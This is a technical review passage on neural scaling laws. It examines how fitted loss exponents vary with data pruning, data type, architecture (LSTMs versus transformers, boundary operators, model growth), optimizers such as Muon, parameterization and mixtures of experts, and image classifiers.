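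Developers can also choose which examples to keep. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that discarding redundant examples can make error fall faster than a power law. In their theory, error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the examples are ranked well enough. They also found faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers.

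Pruning can also help in Hutter's model of memorized features, although the gain is smaller. A random sample of D examples contains only about D^(1/(1+α)) different features, and the remaining examples are repeats. Keeping one example of each feature makes the dataset much smaller without changing the error. The exponent, measured against the number of examples kept, therefore rises from α/(1+α) to α, or from 0.25 to 0.34 when α = 0.34.

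The selection of examples is therefore a relevant perturbation in this model. This is compatible with a fixed exponent for randomly sampled data, because a pruned dataset is no longer a random sample, and pruning requires collecting the full dataset first. Subramanyam and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues (2024), who found that the value of filtering depends on the compute budget, because models trained for longer have to reuse a small clean dataset and gain less from each pass.

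### Images, speech, text and biology

Henighan and colleagues (2020), as described by Han and colleagues, found that the best model size grows with compute at nearly the same rate for images, video and combinations of images and text. This early result seemed to favour universality, but the rate depends only on the ratio of α_N to α_D, so kinds of data with different exponents can share it. Recent fits that include a floor on the loss give the exponents directly.

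| Data | α_N | α_D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 0.35 | 0.33 | Han and colleagues |
| Web text (C4) | – | 0.40 | Subramanyam and colleagues |
| English–German translation | – | 0.25 to 0.26 | Subramanyam and colleagues |
| Photographs (ImageNet), first fit | 0.31 | 0.28 | Han and colleagues |
| Photographs (ImageNet), second fit | 0.27 | 0.31 | Han and colleagues |
| Hospital records | – | 0.32 | Han and colleagues |

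Han and colleagues plot their results for speech without giving exponents. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the same power-law form fits models trained on large commercial graphs, which supports the claim that different kinds of data share this form.

The values in the table cluster around 1/3, as the fixed-exponent claim predicts, but the measurements are too rough to show that they are equal. Two fits to the same photographs give exponents that differ by 0.03 to 0.04. The gap between translation and web text is larger, but it may not be real either. The fitted floor for translation was only 0.07 to 0.15, and if that is too low, the fitted exponent is too low as well.

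The exponent can change with the loss function even when the data stay the same. In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained models ranging from 533 parameters to 100 million to fill in hidden values in data on the activity of 512 genes in 200,000 human cells. α_N was 0.27 when the loss was squared error. It fell to 0.18 when Kendiukhov converted the same results into a Gaussian log-likelihood, which is closer to the loss of a language model.

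The conversion takes the logarithm of the squared error. Close to the floor, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so both exponents must agree for very large models. They differ here because the smallest model's squared error is about 45% above the floor, where the logarithm still curves, and because the second fit has a slightly lower floor. A biologist and a linguist who compared 0.18 with 0.27 could easily mistake this for a difference between cell data and language data.

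Kendiukhov found no usable data exponent α_D. The loss was nearly flat from 25,000 to 200,000 cells, but every run had the same number of training steps, so models with more data made fewer passes over it. The largest model was also slightly worse than the second largest, which makes the fitted loss floor less certain.

Fitting problems of this size could hide real differences in exponent between ordinary datasets, such as WikiText and TinyStories, for which Cagnetta and colleagues predicted 0.14 and 0.19. They are too small to explain the results for scattering amplitudes in particle physics, where α_D ranged from 0.77 to above 2. But the networks trained on amplitudes learn a smooth function without softmax or peaked targets, so their results rule out a fixed exponent for neural networks in general but not for language models.

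## How exponents change with architecture, optimizer and training recipe

Other experiments keep the data the same and change the network or its training. For years the usual view was that a better architecture lowers the loss curve but doesn't make it steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) for this view. Both groups found that exponents changed little between architectures or optimizers.

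Those studies mainly measured how error falls as the training set grows, and an architecture can change α_C without changing α_D. If α_D is 0.35, raising α_N from 0.30 to 0.40 raises α_C from 0.16 to 0.19, but an experiment that varied only the amount of data would show no change in slope. There were also early exceptions. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger α_N for transformers than for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

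### Multipliers that grow with scale

Researchers often compare two methods by their compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss as the new one. Cutting the reducible loss by a factor r takes r^(1/α_C) times as much compute. If the old method has exponent α_old and the new one α_new, the multiplier therefore changes by a factor of

r^(1/α_old − 1/α_new).

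This factor is 1 when the exponents are equal, but when the new method's exponent is larger, the multiplier keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted α_C = 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Lowering the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36, takes about 98 times as much compute for an LSTM (1.36^(1/0.067)) and about 27 times as much for a transformer. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute at the same loss should therefore grow 3.6-fold between the two losses, and they report that it rose from 7.9 to 29.

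### From LSTMs to transformers

The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. All were trained on the same web text, with learning rates tuned separately for each architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of early designs. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so they treat the changes since 2017 as a gain that does not vary with scale. Replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum also left the exponent almost unchanged, although training became less stable.

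The LSTM result is strong evidence that architecture can change the slope, but it comes from very weak models. A reducible loss of 2.5 corresponds to a total loss of 4.4, far above that of any useful language model. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use 128. Gundlach and colleagues found that adding a second LSTM layer worsened performance, but they accept that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling.

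Small errors in these slopes can greatly change estimates at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from training runs of roughly 10^17 operations to 10^22, the scale of a large model in 2023, and estimated that the algorithmic changes they considered had together made training 3,360 times as efficient. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, changed that estimate to 485 or 35,860 times.

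Supporters of the claim that exponents depend on the data can reply that LSTMs are outside the class, as Cagnetta and colleagues exclude shallow networks that learn too slowly within their context. That would leave deep transformers as the class to test.

A growing multiplier can also come from the training recipe, without any change to the network. Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's loss law and calculated the effect of dividing compute in Kaplan's proportions. Model size then grows as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, so the reducible loss is a sum of two terms, one falling as C^−0.25 and the other as C^−0.076. The slope drifts towards 0.076, about half the 0.154 that the best split gives. The penalty is only a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, but it would keep growing. Since α_N and α_D stay fixed in this example, a measured α_C is weak evidence about an architecture unless the developer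 has divided the compute well.

### Growing depth during training

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made changes to transformers that are small compared with the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The running total that a standard transformer's layers correct grows as it passes through the network, so later layers change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. Chen and colleagues divided the layers into an opening block, a core and a closing block, and inserted a *boundary operator* before the core and again before the closing block. If h is the running total and e is the output of the opening block, the operator replaces h with

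Norm(h) + c·e,

where Norm rescales h to a standard size and c is a constant. Later layers can then change the total as much as early ones, and they still have direct access to the input. The operator adds almost no compute and no parameters.

The other change was *model growth*. The model starts training with two passes through its core and switches to four when training is between 50% and 80% complete. In one version, the new passes use copies of the trained core, which are then trained separately. In the other, all passes share one set of weights, so the model gets deeper without storing more parameters.

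Each design was trained on web text at a range of sizes, with about 10^18 to 10^20 operations per run. The table gives compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer.

| Change | At 10^18 | At 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two core passes with separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth, shared weights | about 1.12 | 1.36 |
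| Operator and growth, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers alone gave a constant gain, while the gains from the other changes grew with scale. The fitted α_C was 0.1168 for the version with growth and separate weights and 0.1113 for the standard transformer, both with standard errors below 0.001. The operator's multipliers imply an exponent of about 0.114. About two-thirds of the widening in the last row already appears in the third row, which has the operator but no growth, although Chen and colleagues emphasize growth.

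The same comparison on FineWeb-Edu gave exponents of 0.1146 and 0.1095. Changing the architecture moved the exponent by about 0.005, while changing the dataset moved it by only 0.002. The two datasets are similar, so this doesn't mean that architecture generally matters more than data. But under the data-dependent claim, a change of this kind in a deep transformer should have no effect on the exponent.

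### Tuning as a source of exponents

The differences are small enough for bad tuning to create or hide them, so Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately. They first adjusted its hyperparameters at a small size, then found its best number of tokens per parameter, the best time for growth where it applied, and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. When they instead gave the model with the boundary operator the standard transformer's hyperparameters, its loss at the small size rose by only 0.008, but its advantage stopped growing with scale. Without separate tuning, the operator would have appeared to change only the coefficient.

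Tuning errors can also exaggerate a gain. The standard transformer needed the steepest cut in learning rate as it grew, so keeping each design's learning rate constant across sizes hurt it most and made the new designs look better than they were. Chen and colleagues corrected for this, but they used the same batch size for all models. The best batch size may also change with scale at a different rate for each design.

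These results may partly explain the older view, because researchers who compare architectures with one shared recipe would miss an improvement like the operator's. Nobody has gone back to check how many of the constant-factor gains in earlier studies would become changes in the exponent with better tuning.

### The limits of a hundredfold range

The multipliers come from interpolating between measured losses, so the growth from 1.30 to 1.55 doesn't depend on the fitted loss floor. The slopes differ between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, but they may not differ at much larger scales, because effective exponents can drift.

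If the multiplier grows as a power of compute from 1.30 to 1.55, it is 1.42 at the halfway point, 10^19 operations. If it is instead levelling off towards 1.9, so that the two designs eventually have the same exponent, a smooth curve of this kind through the same endpoints gives 1.44 at halfway. The two values differ by less than 2% in compute, and Chen and colleagues found that retuning the remaining hyperparameters could move a multiplier by up to 3%. But at 10^25 operations, the first curve would reach 2.4 and the second only 1.8.

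Chen and colleagues tested their curve outside the fitted range. They trained a model with growth and separate weights, ending at 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. This is good evidence for the forecast of that model's performance but weak evidence for a lasting difference in exponents, because they didn't train a standard transformer with the same compute. Their multiplier of 1.8 at this scale relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard model.

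The forecast error of 0.03 is also large compared with the effect. Judging from the losses of the smaller models, it corresponds to roughly 1.4 times as much compute at this scale. If the compute advantage had grown from 1.6 to 1.8 times, the loss would be only about 0.01 lower than if it had stayed at 1.6. A standard transformer might have beaten its own forecast by a similar amount.

How to describe such small differences is partly a matter of choice. Chen and colleagues call a 4.9% rise in the exponent, from 0.1113 to 0.1168, an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues call a 4.5% rise, from 0.089 to 0.093, nearly scale-invariant. The two papers differ more in their wording than in their numbers, although Gundlach and colleagues have good reason to be cautious because their tuning was less thorough.

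The best evidence that the effect is real is that the operator gave a constant gain when Chen and colleagues fixed the depth at 11 layers and changed only the width. They suggest that standard transformers waste a growing share of their layers as they get deeper, and that the operator recovers those layers. In Liu and Gore's theory, this would mean that the layers of a standard transformer don't keep reducing the loss as 1/ℓ. The theory also predicts α_C = 1/6, or 0.167, but none of the exponents from Chen's or Gundlach's groups is above 0.12. Those exponents come mostly from small models, though, and the Chinchilla fits give values much closer to 1/6.

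### The optimizer in random-feature models

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report a much larger change in the exponent from switching the optimizer. They used a random-feature model like that of Maloney and colleagues, with N from 25 to 5,000 features and data whose kth eigenvalue fell as k^−(1+s).

One study compared gradient descent with the natural gradient, which rescales each step so that the network learns bright and faint modes at the same rate. The table gives α_N with 95% confidence intervals.

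| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| Simplified Adam | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
| Simplified Muon | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

The gap is small when the spectrum is nearly flat and much larger when it is steep. This fits their explanation that, as in Bordelon's lazy networks, gradient descent has barely learned the weakest modes when training stops, and a steeper spectrum has more of these modes.

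But these probably aren't different scaling exponents in the usual sense. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, while the natural gradient went straight to the best solution. With unlimited steps, gradient descent would reach essentially the same solution, so the gap between the two comes from stopping early. Ramani and Jain report that at s = 1 and N = 5,000, gradient descent's loss was still 86% above the optimum. If it had been at the optimum for N = 200, the smallest size in the fit, this excess alone would lower the exponent by 0.19, almost the entire difference between 0.314 and 0.118.

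With the number of steps fixed, adding features eventually stops helping gradient descent, because it has no time to learn the modes they could represent. Its curve therefore bends, and a power law fits it poorly (R² = 0.81, compared with 0.996 for the natural gradient). Ramani and Jain acknowledge that the limited training budget causes part of the effect, and argue that limited training is the relevant case in practice. Developers do stop early, but they usually train larger models for more steps, so the slope for gradient descent would depend on how fast the number of steps grows with model size.

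### Muon in language models

Measurements on language models don't show Muon's advantage over Adam growing with scale, which it would if Muon raised the exponent there as its simplified version does here. Some members of Chen's group had earlier found that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon for models from about 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain stayed roughly constant when they scaled the hyperparameters carefully. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that it shrank from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

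Chen and colleagues may have found part of the reason for the disagreement. In their experiments, Muon's gain stayed constant when only width increased, but shrank when depth increased too. Ramani and Jain suggest other possibilities, including that large networks learn features that even out the spectrum on their own, which would leave the optimizer less to do. They propose training language models with both optimizers on ordinary text and on a version with a flattened spectrum. If their explanation is right, Muon should lose its advantage on the flattened version.

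If Muon's gain over Adam stayed constant as models grew, the choice between them would be an irrelevant perturbation, as it is for the best tuned loss in Lee and colleagues' single-layer model. A shrinking gain is harder to interpret, because Muon could have a smaller exponent or the training recipe could suit it less well at large sizes.

### Parameterization and mixtures of experts

A network's parameterization is the set of rules for how its starting weights and learning rates change with width. Maximal update parameterization sets these rules so that training changes the internal features by a similar amount at every width. Barkeshli and colleagues used two recipes for natural text that differed in parameterization. The recipe with maximal update parameterization had a larger α_N but a smaller α_D. Doubling the number of layers hardly changed α_N. The last column of the table follows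 from the formula for compute-optimal training.

| Parameterization | Layers | α_N | α_D | Implied α_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Maximal update | 2 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Maximal update | 4 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.36 ± 0.09 | 0.21 |

An α_N of 0.50 instead of 0.35 would be a big improvement for a developer with unlimited data, but for one with limited compute, the two changes nearly cancel. The main practical difference would be that the best model size grows more slowly with compute and the best amount of data grows faster.

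Barkeshli and colleagues call the result preliminary. The standard runs also used contexts twice as long and batches of 512 sequences instead of 100, so the parameterization may not have caused the difference. Barkeshli and colleagues also cite Dey and colleagues (2023), who kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and found that maximal update parameterization lowered the loss by only about 1%.

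Mixture-of-experts models are another unsettled case. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so they can store more parameters without needing more compute per token. Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws by Krajewski and colleagues (2024) that predict a growing advantage over ordinary transformers as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain, based on published estimates, and ran no experiments of their own. Both could be right if the gain is constant for a fixed set of experts but grows when developers adjust the number and size of the experts at each compute budget.

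### Shared laws for image classifiers

In language-model experiments, the differences between architectures are mostly small, and the fits are fragile. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, found much larger differences in image classifiers that still follow the same laws. They trained simple convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on three datasets. They plotted test error against a norm λ, which grew throughout training, rather than against training time. The norm measures how strongly the network's layers can stretch an input, with a correction for how many directions the layers use.

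Their account of how error depends on data has three parts.

1. Early in training, the error falls as λ^−γ₁, along the same curve for every training-set size D.
2. The norm at which the test error is lowest grows as D^γ₂.
3. For large D, whole learning curves coincide once each is divided by its lowest error and the norm where that occurs. This extends the early power law to the best point of each curve, so the lowest error falls as D^(−γ₁γ₂).

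The third part is necessary because the early power law ends before the error reaches its minimum. The table gives the directly measured data exponents, with the predicted values γ₁γ₂ in brackets.

| Network | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.52 (0.88) | 0.25 (0.28) | 0.16 (0.16) |
| Residual | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.34) |
| Vision transformer | 0.54 (0.47) | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.11 (0.21) |

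The predictions are good for the convolutional and residual networks on the two CIFAR datasets. They are less convincing for vision transformers, where γ₁ is very small and γ₂ is very large. On CIFAR-100, for example, the best norm would have to grow as about the 40th power of the amount of data.

In every kind of network, the exponent falls from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, so the data has a consistent effect. But on CIFAR-100 the residual network's exponent is more than twice the convolutional network's, well outside the estimated errors. Doubling the data would cut the residual network's error by 23% and the convolutional network's by 10%. The shared-form claim predicts this difference. A data-dependent theory would have to explain why two networks that both learn the task well differ so much.

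The collapse in step 3 is not evidence against this, because D'Amico and colleagues found a different common curve for each combination of network and dataset. But they used only one size and one standard set of hyperparameters for each, so some of the gap between architectures could come from a network that is too small for the larger training sets, or from settings that suit one architecture better than another.
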